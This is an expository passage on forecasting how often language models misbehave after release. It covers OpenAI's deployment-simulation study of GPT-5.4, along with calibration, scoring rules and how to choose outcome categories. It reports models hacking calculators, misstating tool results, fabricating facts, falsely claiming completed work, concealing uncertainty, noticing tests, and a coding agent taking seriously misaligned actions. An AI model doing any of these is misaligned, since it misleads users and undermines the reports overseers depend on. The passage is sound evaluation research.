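A developer may also want to forecast behaviour absent from testing that might appear once users send far more prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that a random response to it shows the behaviour. They take the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability p to −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest values should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they can extend the line to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

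The forecast depends on what counts as the behaviour. For instructions on making a dangerous substance, Jones and colleagues used three definitions:

- the model writes one particular sentence of instructions;
- the model writes a key ingredient at the right point in that sentence, given that it has already written the words before it;
- the ingredient appears anywhere in a randomly sampled response.

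These definitions can give very different probabilities for the same prompt. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing the sentence's opening, then a 50% chance of naming the ingredient, and then a 20% chance of finishing the sentence in the exact words. The full sentence has a probability of 0.001%, while the ingredient has a probability of 50% given the opening. Jones and colleagues point out that the first definition doesn't count the same instructions in a different word order. The third does, but it would also count a refusal that names the ingredient. They used the first two definitions for most experiments because these take little compute, and tested the third on a smaller scale.

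When a behaviour is split into kinds, the chances of each kind occurring at least once can add up to more than the chance of the behaviour occurring at least once. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 response in 100,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one case in 100,000 responses is 63%. If we split the fault into two equally common kinds, each has a 39% chance of occurring at least once, and these add up to 79%. The forecasts are coherent because the two kinds are mutually exclusive within a single response, but both can occur over the whole period. A forecaster can therefore add their rates but not their chances of occurring at least once.

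### Simulating a release

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 by Williams and colleagues take prompts from real conversations, which largely avoids having to invent a distribution. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of points in users' recent conversations with the current model, and remove everything after the user's message at each point.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
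4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for each grader, and use the rates the graders find as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether the rates rose or fell as predicted, and how close the forecasts were.

Developers fix the list of categories before they see the results. This order matters because someone who could redraw the categories afterwards might merge those with bad forecasts into those with good ones, even without meaning to.

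The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Its rates therefore apply to only part of these models' use.

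### Where the 20 categories came from

Eleven of the categories concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. Williams and colleagues took these from OpenAI's system cards. The other nine concern misaligned behaviour and awareness of being tested. They refine a list that members of the same team published in December 2025.

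The categories on this list come from faults people discovered in models, not from a theory of everything a model could do wrong. Calculator hacking is on the list because GPT-5.1 started doing it. Without that category, a grader might have put some calculator hacking responses under Lying About Tools, which covers misstated tool outputs and invented results that the model attributes to tools. The boundary between the two categories reflects the order in which people discovered the faults as well as any difference between them.

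Harassment covers abusive content "outside the hate category", so moving a type of insult between the two categories would change both rates but not their total. Other categories can overlap, and Williams and colleagues don't report how often a response received more than one label.

Several categories depend on the model's private reasoning as well as its visible answer. A response counts as Fabricated Facts if the model presents something as true although its private reasoning indicates that it isn't. The same false sentence would be an honest mistake if the reasoning showed no doubt. The finest partition for these categories therefore has to include the reasoning text, which people outside the company usually can't see.

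Williams and colleagues tested how much this disadvantages outsiders. They had the models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and graded the misalignment categories with and without the models' reasoning. The forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The older prompts were a clearer disadvantage, as the average factor over all the categories was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations.

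### What the researchers registered

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- H1: the simulation forecasts rates more accurately than assuming that they will stay the same as for GPT-5.2.
- H2: the simulation forecasts rates more accurately than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave.
- H3: no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT at or above a rate of about 0.003%.

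They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The update changed the forecast rates but not the categories, the hypotheses or the scoring. The categories were therefore chosen before the release, while the final forecasts were only made before the team had seen the results.

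After seeing the results, the team found two errors. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for Fabricated Facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. They had also miscalculated the rates for the Challenging Prompts comparison. The published results correct both errors.

### How close were the forecasts?

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

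The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the categories differ so much in frequency. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for showing awareness of a test to 322.3 for Fabricated Facts, and any forecast that gets this broad order right will have a high correlation. Calculated from the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both figures would probably have been much lower if the categories had similar frequencies.

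The results for the first two hypotheses were mixed. The simulation beat the GPT-5.2 rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support H1 (p = 0.66). It beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047 for the average score. Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirming H2, because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the results. The forecasts from before the release gave p = 0.13.

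The simulation did better at predicting change. Among the categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts for seven. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were closer to the actual rates than the GPT-5.2 rates were in eight of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is useful to developers, who mostly need warning of faults that are about to become more common, although nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

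The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common after release as the simulation had forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. To check, they had GPT-5.4 respond again to prompts from its own release, so that only the simulated environment could differ from the real one. Most of the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the cause was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from the product's and which they have since fixed.

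The true rate also changes over time. For the earlier models, rates in many categories changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced it. Updates to the product's instructions may explain some of this. The mix of conversations also changes, so Williams and colleagues now suspect they should have used only the most recent ones.

### Merging two categories

The size of the largest error depends on the list. Suppose OpenAI had never separated calculator hacking from Lying About Tools. If no response received both labels, the published rates for the combined category would add up as follows. (The last row is simple addition and does not come from the study.)

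| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Actual per 100,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold |
| Lying About Tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold |
| Both merged, no overlap | 199.9 | 242.0 | 1.2-fold |

Even if some responses had both labels, the error for the merged category couldn't exceed a factor of about 1.2, because Lying About Tools is much more common than the other label.

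The merged forecast looks far better, although the simulation is the same. The number of unpredicted misbehaving responses rose from 33.5 per 100,000 for calculator hacking alone to 42.1 for the merged category. Someone estimating how often users will receive a false answer about tools may reasonably prefer the merged category. But an engineer deciding whether to fix calculator hacking before release needs the separate forecast, which was badly wrong.

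Merging could have changed which method did better under H1. The registered test averages a penalty over the categories, with equal weight for each. The simulation's total penalty over the 20 categories was 0.000646 higher than that of the GPT-5.2 rates. With the two categories merged, and assuming no overlap between them, it would have been about 0.00005 lower. The simulation was much better than the GPT-5.2 rates on Lying About Tools, and merging removes most of its penalty for calculator hacking. An advantage that small would still not have supported H1, but it shows how much the comparison depended on the boundary between the two categories.

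### Looking for misbehaviour that is not on the list

H3 concerns faults outside the 20 categories, which a true partition would put in a catch-all category. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, using an automated audit. They assumed that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds.

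They then calculated how common a kind must be to be almost certain to appear at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. With up to ten such kinds, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The audit found no new kind, so on these assumptions they could conclude that none had a rate of 0.00286% or more.

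This conclusion depends on what counts as one kind. Imagine a new fault in which the model claims to have checked a source that it never opened, with a rate of 0.004%. That is above the threshold, so H3 is false. If the people reviewing the audit split it into claims about web pages and claims about the user's own documents, with 0.002% each, both kinds are below the threshold and H3 is true. The model has behaved in the same way in both cases. (The example and its rates are invented, and only the threshold comes from the study.)

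The audit might still find both halves of the split fault. Each would appear about 14 times on average and has roughly an 89% chance of appearing at least ten times, so detection is still likely, although the threshold no longer guarantees it. Rare faults could also add up. Ten kinds, each just below the threshold, would have a combined rate of almost 29 per 100,000, not far below the actual rate of calculator hacking.

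Williams and colleagues registered their rules for deciding what counts as a new kind, which prevents anyone from splitting a fault afterwards to save the hypothesis. They acknowledge that the number of kinds depends on how detailed the rules are. Another team could have registered finer rules just as honestly and would have found H3 easier to confirm.

Little evidence so far supports the assumption that the audit finds everything that appears ten times. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that fault was relatively common. The simulation may not produce a single case of a much rarer fault. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends also deliberately trying to provoke dangerous failures.

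### Forecasts for coding agents and later models

Simulating a coding agent is harder, because it may make hundreds of calls to other software in one run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the software's replies, with access to the original run, a copy of the code and a database of past replies. A GPT-5.4 judge compared real and simulated continuations of the same runs. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

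OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work than with GPT-5.5, and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It tested each category for a change at a significance level of 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. If there were 20 categories and no real changes, about two would be expected to pass the test by chance, and a longer list would produce more of these false positives. The simulation also predicted more fabricated facts, but OpenAI was less worried about this because the rate was very low and the grader for that category is known to be less precise.

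Checking these forecasts has been difficult. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time it had the real rates, it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the forecasts. It said it would make such checks a priority for future system cards.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a coding agent inside the company, would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and its monitoring of real use showed an increase close to the one forecast. OpenAI's safety overview for the later GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol. Comparisons over a longer series of models are less reliable because, according to the GPT-5.6 card, its severity levels are similar to those in earlier cards but not directly comparable. A change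 in the level 3 rate between cards may therefore be partly due to a change in how level 3 is defined.

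## Can calibration or a score show that one partition is better?

Once a developer knows how often a released model misbehaved, it can check its forecasts with the two standard methods, calibration and proper scoring rules. Running either check on several partitions and keeping the one on which the forecasts did best is not a sound way to choose a partition.

### What calibration requires

Calibration is simple for a yes-or-no event. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 runs a 10% chance of misbehaviour, about 100 should misbehave, and the observed rate should match the forecast at every other stated probability too.

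With three or more cells, a forecast is a list of probabilities, or vector, and calibration can mean several things. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, work out which of these meanings imply which others. The strictest looks at all the cases with the same complete forecast (f₁, ..., fₖ) and requires, for every cell i, that

P(cell i happens | forecast is (f₁, ..., fₖ)) = fᵢ.

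They call this auto-calibration, but "full-vector calibration" is easier to remember. Class-wise calibration is weaker. It treats each cell as a separate yes-or-no question and pools all cases where that cell got the same probability, whatever probabilities the other cells got.

Top-category calibration, usually called confidence calibration, considers only the cell with the highest probability. When the forecaster gives the top cell 70%, that cell should happen 70% of the time. Suppose the forecast is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the true rates are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The forecast passes because the first cell happens 40% of the time, even though the second cell is more likely than stated and the third is much less likely.

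Top-category calibration is nearly useless for the coding agent. "Acceptable" will almost always be the top category, so a forecaster could pass the check however they divided the remaining 10% among the four faults.

With two cells, full-vector and class-wise calibration both reduce to the yes-or-no definition, but top-category calibration is still weaker. A forecaster might say "70% yes" on some questions and "70% no" on an equal number of others, and be right 60% of the time on the first group and 80% on the second. The top category then happens 70% of the time overall, although neither group is calibrated.

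### Cells and bins

To measure calibration, analysts usually sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, because a forecaster may state hundreds of different probabilities, each only a few times. These bins are easy to confuse with the partition's cells, which divide what the agent might do.

The choice of probability bins can change whether forecasts look calibrated, even if the outcome cells stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of misbehaviour to each of 500 runs and 8% to each of another 500, and 25 runs misbehave in each group. The forecasts imply 10 + 40 = 50 misbehaving runs, which matches the actual total, so a single bin from 0 to 10% shows perfect calibration. Separate bins show that 5% of runs misbehaved in both groups, so the forecasts did not separate riskier runs from safer ones.

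Finer cells make this problem worse. If every probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts over two cells but 1,001 over five. Few developers would have enough runs to check each of the 1,001 separately. Resin and colleagues consider full-vector calibration very hard to check except in the yes-or-no case. As a compromise, they suggest checking three weaker properties together: top-category calibration, whether the average forecast for each cell matches how often that cell occurs, and whether the cell named as most likely is the most likely one.

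### Stating the long-run rates

A forecaster who knows how often each cell happens in the long run, and states those rates every time, is calibrated on any partition. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let the long-run rates of the k cells be r₁ to rₖ. The forecaster gives the vector (r₁, ..., rₖ) in every case.
2. Full-vector calibration looks at all the cases with the same forecast. Here, that means all the cases.
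3. Cell i happens in a share rᵢ of them, which is exactly what the forecaster said.

Calibration alone can't select a partition, because the proof doesn't depend on what the cells are. If 90% of the agent's runs are acceptable, a forecast of 90% acceptable and 10% unacceptable is calibrated on two cells. If the unacceptable runs are split into four cells with rates of 4%, 2%, 3% and 1%, a forecast that matches those rates is calibrated on five cells. If half of the agent's reports contain an even number of letters, a forecast of 50% for "even" and 50% for "odd" is also perfectly calibrated, although nobody would want that partition.

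A real forecaster has to estimate the rates, and may do so better on some partitions than on others because of how much data they have for each cell. Having rates that are easier to estimate doesn't make a partition a better way to describe the agent.

### Merging and splitting cells

A forecaster with full-vector calibration stays calibrated when we merge cells and add their probabilities. Suppose there are three cells, and we merge the second and third. Whenever the full forecast was (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the second and third cells each happened 25% of the time, so the merged cell happened 50% of the time. Whenever it was (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), they happened 40% and 10% of the time, so the merged cell also happened 50% of the time. Both forecasts become (0.5, 0.5) after the merger. The merged cell happened 50% of the time in each group of cases, so it also happened 50% of the time in the two groups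 combined, and the merged forecast is calibrated. The same reasoning works for any probabilities and any number of cells.

A forecaster who is calibrated on one partition may not be calibrated after a cell is split. Suppose a forecaster always says (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the true rates are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the last two cells are merged, the forecast and the true rates are both (0.5, 0.5), so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. With three cells, the second outcome happens much more often than forecast and the third much less often. Good calibration on "acceptable" and "misbehaviour" is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows which fault is likely.

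Calibration is a biased way to compare partitions. Merging cells can hide a mistake but can't create one, so anyone who looks for the partition with the best calibration will tend to choose one with fewer cells. In the extreme case, the only cell is "something happens", and a forecast that gives it a probability of 100% is always calibrated.

Even merging cells can break the weaker kinds of calibration. In the earlier example of top-category calibration, the forecast was (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the true rates were (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). If we merge the first two cells, the top category has a forecast of 0.7 but a true rate of 0.9.

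Class-wise calibration can fail too, which matters to a developer that checks each fault separately. Resin and colleagues give a set of four forecasts that we can apply to runs in which the agent has misbehaved. Each forecast gives the suspected fault 40% and the other three 20% each, and the forecaster suspects each fault equally often. "Dishonest" again means a false claim of completion or an invented tool result.

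| Suspected fault | True rate, false claim | True rate, invented result | True rate, needless confirmation | True rate, action outside the task | "Dishonest", forecast | "Dishonest", true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Invented result | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Needless confirmation | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Action outside the task | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

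The forecast is calibrated for each fault. When the forecaster gives a false claim a 40% chance, it happens 40% of the time. When the forecaster gives it 20%, the true rates are 10%, 10% and 40%, which average 20%. The same holds for the other three faults. But the forecast for "dishonest", which is the sum of the four, moves between 40% and 60% while the true rate stays at 50%. Checking the calibration of each fault separately would not reveal this error.

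### The log score on a finer partition

A proper scoring rule avoids some of these problems because it also penalises vague forecasts. It gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs about a given set of events, but scores on two different sets of events are not necessarily comparable.

The log score is the simplest case. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the cell that happened and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if the forecaster gave that cell a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if the probability was 1/2.

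Suppose the agent makes a false claim. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(false claim) = P(misbehaviour) × P(false claim | misbehaviour).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−ln P(false claim) = −ln P(misbehaviour) − ln P(false claim | misbehaviour).

The left side is the loss on the fine partition. The right side is the loss on the coarse partition plus an extra loss for the detail. The extra loss can't be negative, because no probability is above 1. Splitting cells therefore never lowers a forecaster's log loss, whichever cell happens.

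This holds even for forecasts that are exactly right. If the true rates are 0.5 and 0.5, a correct forecast has an expected loss of

0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.69.

Split the second cell into two equally likely parts, and the expected loss of a correct forecast becomes

0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04.

The second forecaster knows everything the first one knows, and also how the second cell divides, but has a higher loss because the question is harder.

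For the coding agent, the difference is large enough that a forecaster with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities. A forecaster who gives all five cells their correct probabilities has an expected loss of 0.45. A forecaster who uses two cells and gives misbehaviour a probability of 25%, when the true rate is 10%, has an expected loss of 0.40. The one-cell partition again has the lowest loss, at zero.

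### The Brier score

For a correct forecast, the expected Brier score is 1 − (p₁² + ... + pₙ²), which also gets worse when someone splits a cell. If the parts have probabilities b and c, the increase is

(b + c)² − b² − c² = 2bc.

| Correct forecast | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.625 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.180 |
| 0.9, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.187 |

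Splitting a cell can improve the Brier score of an incorrect forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives misbehaviour 50% when the true rate is 10%. With two cells, acceptable and misbehaving, the score is 0.5 whatever happens. If the forecaster divides misbehaviour into two kinds and gives each 25%, an acceptable run scores 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375 and a misbehaving run scores 0.875. Acceptable runs are nine times as common, so the expected score falls to 0.425. The forecaster still gives misbehaviour a total of 50%, but the score is lower because squaring penalises an error less when it is spread over two cells.

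People also calculate the Brier score in two ways. For yes-or-no questions, many count only the squared error for "yes", while others add the squared errors for both cells, which doubles the score. Someone who overlooks this when comparing scores could find a twofold difference between identical forecasts.

### Comparisons that do work

There are two sound ways to compare forecasters who used different partitions. One is to merge their cells until they match, then score everyone on the merged cells. The forecaster with five correct probabilities adds up those for the four faults, gets 10% for misbehaviour, and has an expected log loss of 0.33 on two cells. The forecaster who said 25% still has 0.40, so the more accurate forecaster now ranks first. If one forecaster divides misbehaviour by honesty and another by how much damage it does, both can still merge their cells into "acceptable" and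 "misbehaviour". But merging gives neither forecaster credit for the detail.

The other way is to measure the gain over a baseline on the same cells. Suppose the agent misbehaves on 2% of short tasks and 18% of long ones, and half of its tasks are short. A baseline forecaster always gives misbehaviour a probability of 10%, the overall rate, while a better one bases its forecast on the task's length. Both know that misbehaviour divides among four kinds of fault in the proportions 40, 20, 30 and 10 percent on every task.

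| | Baseline's log loss | Better forecaster's log loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 0.325 | 0.285 | 0.040 |
| Five cells | 0.453 | 0.413 | 0.040 |

Both losses rise by the same amount with five cells, so the gain doesn't change. The gain would have risen if the better forecaster had also known which faults go with long tasks. The baseline has to come from past rates. A baseline that gives every cell the same probability would be worse with five cells than with two, so the same forecast would seem to contain much more information with five.

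Gains can't show which partition is better either, because they have the opposite bias to raw losses. If forecasters use their information correctly, splitting cells never lowers the expected gain in log score and can raise it. Suppose half of the acceptable runs end with a report in English and half with one in French, always matching the user's language. A forecaster who reads the user's message can predict the language with certainty, which adds about 0.62 to the gain. This is 15 times as much as the forecaster gained from knowing which tasks were long, but it doesn't help anyone who is worried about misbehaviour. Merging two categories in the GPT-5.4 study would also have changed which method had the better average score.

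Resin (2023), in *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, developed scores that can compare forecasts naming only a few of the categories with complete forecasts, and found the Brier score particularly suitable. The method pads an incomplete forecast by sharing the leftover probability equally among the unnamed categories. Someone who says only "90% acceptable" would get 2.5% for each of the agent's four faults. The expected Brier score is then 0.1875, compared with 0.1870 for a completely correct forecast, so knowing how the rare faults divide barely improves the expected score. The method also requires someone to fix the list of categories first, and the padding depends on that list. Adding a fifth fault would reduce each share to 2%.

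### Seidenfeld's criticism

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (Seidenfeld 2022, first published in 1985) that calibration is a poor standard even when nobody disputes the categories. He objects separately to its use in the long run, in the short run and in surveys.

Forecasters who have coherent probabilities and learn each result before making the next forecast are practically certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. They think their errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they expect the errors to cancel. This is true even of two forecasters who disagree about every run, or of one who uses two cells and another who uses five. Expecting long-run calibration therefore gives neither forecaster a reason to switch to the other's view.

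Past calibration still has value despite this objection, because an actual record can show that one of them was wrong. But a good record is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem. Höltgen cites a proof by Foster and Vohra that, under mild assumptions, a forecaster who partly randomises can achieve a low calibration error with high probability. Forecasters who use such methods rely on their past errors, and often end up just stating the overall rate.

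In the short run, a calibration score rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of five runs has a 20% chance of misbehaviour, and that each of another five has a 60% chance. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, perfect calibration requires exactly one misbehaving run in the first group and three in the second, which has a probability of 14%. If the forecaster instead reports 40% for all ten runs, perfect calibration requires only that exactly four of them misbehave, which has a probability of 28%. The Brier score, where lower is better, doesn't reward this misreporting. Counting both cells, the forecaster expects an average score per run of 0.40 from the honest forecasts and 0.48 from reporting 40% for every run.

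The objection to surveys is that their questions are often connected. For example, the agent might run 100 tasks with the same new tool, with a 10% chance that a flaw in the tool makes the agent invent a result every time. A forecast of 10% for each task is correct, but the observed rate of invented results will be either 0% or 100%. Adjusting the forecaster's later probabilities based on this survey would make them worse.

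Exactly one cell of a partition happens on each run. Suppose a survey asks a separate yes-or-no question about each of the agent's five cells, and the forecaster gives every cell 20%. One answer in five is yes on every run, so the 20% forecasts come true exactly 20% of the time. With two cells at 50% each, the forecasts come true exactly half the time. The principle of indifference therefore appears perfectly calibrated under both partitions, although it gives misbehaviour a probability of 80% under one and 50% under the other. It appears so only because questions about different cells have been mistakenly pooled. Class-wise calibration checks each cell separately, and would quickly show that "acceptable" happens far more often than 20% of the time.

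### Calibration on outcomes that matter equally

If pooling some events makes calibration meaningless, one needs a reason to pool others. Höltgen proposes one based on people's use of forecasts to make decisions. How well a decision turns out for someone depends on how much each outcome is worth to them, called its utility. Someone who cares equally about several events needs to know how many of them will happen, but not which ones.

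Suppose there are d predictions. Prediction i gives an event probability pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The person gets utility uᵢ(1) in the first case and uᵢ(0) in the second. The total is

total utility = the sum over all i of [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)].

Höltgen's result is that calibration on sets of equal utility, where the probabilities in each set add up to the number of events that happen, is enough to predict the total. The derivation is short:

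1. Collect all the events that would bring the same utility u if they happened. Together they contribute u times the number that do happen, which is u times the sum of their yᵢ.
2. By calibration on this set, the sum of the yᵢ equals the sum of the pᵢ, so we can replace one with the other.
3. Do the same for the events that would bring the same utility if they did not happen, using 1 − yᵢ and 1 − pᵢ.
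4. After these replacements, the total is the sum of pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0), which contains only the predictions.

This final sum is the expected utility. So if the predictions for two policies are both calibrated in this way, the policy with the higher expected total will bring the higher total.

Suppose the coding agent's false claims and invented tool results each take an hour to fix, a needless request for confirmation takes a minute, and an action outside the task takes ten hours. A developer forecasts 1,000 runs.

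| Fault | Cost of each | Forecast number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of completion | 1 hour | 40 | 25 |
| Invented tool result | 1 hour | 20 | 35 |
| Needless request for confirmation | 1 minute | 30 | 30 |
| Action outside the task | 10 hours | 10 | 10 |

The developer was wrong about the first two faults but right about their sum, so the forecast total of 160.5 hours is exactly right. If the last two numbers had been 20 and 20, their sum would still be 40, as forecast, but the total time would be about 100 hours higher. Merging two faults here can be very misleading unless they take the same amount of time.

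In Höltgen's example, a person loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting caught in the rain without one, so carrying it is worthwhile when the probability of rain is above 25%. To predict the total loss under this rule, the forecasts need to be calibrated only on two groups of days, those with forecasts above 25% and those with forecasts below it, each taken as a whole. If the forecasts are calibrated at every stated probability, people with different losses can choose other thresholds and still predict their totals.

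Even then, calibration doesn't make forecasts equally useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who hears "30%" every morning always carries an umbrella and loses 0.7 a day. Another forecaster says 5% on half the days and 55% on the rest, and is also calibrated. Someone who follows these forecasts leaves the umbrella at home on the 5% days and loses 0.3 a day. Resin notes that, among calibrated forecasts, those with less uncertainty typically lead to better decisions.

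### How far the result reaches

The derivation assumes exact calibration, which real forecasts won't achieve. Höltgen shows that approximate calibration gives an approximately correct total, but the errors have to be smallest where the stakes are highest. If the developer's forecast is off by five actions outside the task, the total is off by 50 hours, compared with five minutes for the same error in needless confirmations.

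The forecaster also has to expect calibration before seeing the outcomes. Höltgen justifies this expectation by arguing that most large samples resemble the population they come from. If a method's probabilities were too high or too low by 20 percentage points on average, the error would look smaller than 5 points in fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases. This is reassuring for ordinary events if future cases resemble past ones. It is of little help with a fault that occurs in 1 run in 10,000, because an error of 5 points would be 500 times the true rate.

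The result also requires more of the forecasts as people consider more policies. There are 2ᵈ ways to make d yes-or-no decisions, and comparing them all would require knowing every outcome in advance. The umbrella example avoids this by considering only threshold rules. If the harm from getting wet also depended on the wind, the forecasts would need to be calibrated separately on windy and calm days. Similarly, a forecast that predicts total harm for one of the agent's users may fail for another who finds invented tool results far more damaging than false claims. This leaves open whether differences in utility can justify a partition.

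Höltgen is most cautious about rare decisions with very high stakes, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer. Over thousands of runs, the developer can hope that errors will cancel. Someone making a single high-stakes decision has no large set of equally important events over which errors could cancel. Good calibration in the past is still some reason to trust the forecast, but Höltgen thinks more risk aversion may be sensible in these cases. A developer deciding whether to release a system that might do irreversible harm would be in much the same position.

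## Can the choice be justified without circularity?

Since calibration and scores can't justify a partition, a forecaster needs another reason for choosing one. If a forecaster gives each of the coding agent's five cells a probability of 20%, and defends the choice of cells by saying they are equally likely, the defence assumes the probabilities in question. Most of the better reasons also depend on a judgement of probability. How much this matters depends on the kind of circularity.

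### Three kinds of circle

Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, argues that finding a circle in someone's reasoning isn't enough to reject it. Some circles produce contradictions, some leave a question open, and many do no harm. Three are relevant to choosing a partition:

- begging the question, where a premise already contains the conclusion;
- self-endorsement, where someone judges a method by its own results;
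- mutual adjustment, where two sets of estimates repeatedly correct each other.

The forecaster who called the five cells equally likely begged the question. The argument therefore gives no support for 20%, though that figure could still be right. A forecaster can legitimately work out what a premise implies, as when adding four fault rates to get 10%, as long as this is done openly. Norton objects to pretending to have gained more than the premise supplied.

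Trusting a religious text because of its own claim to infallibility is an example of self-endorsement. A developer could make a similar mistake with a grader. Suppose the grader finds invented tool results in 2% of runs, the developer forecasts 2% for the next month, and the same grader then finds 2% again. The second figure tests the forecast fairly, because it could have been 6%. But it doesn't test whether the grader can recognise an invented result, since a grader that made the same mistakes in both months could also have found 2% twice.

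Mutual adjustment can be sound, as in Norton's example of radiocarbon dating. Historians date an object from historical evidence, while physicists measure its carbon-14, half of which decays every 5,730 years. Physicists first assumed that old objects had started with the same level of carbon-14 as new ones, and the two sets of dates disagreed. Researchers then used objects of known age to work out the past levels and corrected the radiocarbon dates. Each method can now check the other, because they use different information and an error in one tends to show up as a disagreement.

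Mutual adjustment leaves the answer open when there isn't enough information. The chemist John Dalton needed atomic weights to work out the formula of water, but he needed the formula to work out the weights. He chose HO, and it took chemists over half a century to find the evidence for H₂O.

A developer with an untested grader is in Dalton's position. Suppose the grader catches all misbehaviour and flags 10% of runs. The true rate could be 10% with no false alarms, 5% with false alarms in 5.3% of acceptable runs, or zero with false alarms in 10% of them. The developer could calculate the true rate from the false-alarm rate, or the reverse, but needs to know one of them first. If people read 200 of the flagged runs and found that 100 were acceptable, the true rate would be about 5%. They might also find borderline cases, rewrite the definition of misbehaviour, and run the grader again. Repeating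 the process is reasonable as long as each round of checking could show that the previous one was wrong.

### Equal evidence

One way to justify giving the cells of a partition equal probability is to argue that the evidence supports them equally. Laplace's critics asked whether "equally possible" just means "equally probable", and the same question of circularity arises when we decide which differences in the evidence are relevant.

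The evidence for two outcomes is never exactly alike. Even the faces of a die have different numbers on them. To call the evidence equal, someone has to judge that the remaining differences don't matter. According to *On the Principle of Indifference*, Keynes treated a piece of evidence E as irrelevant to an outcome O, roughly, if

P(O | E) = P(O).

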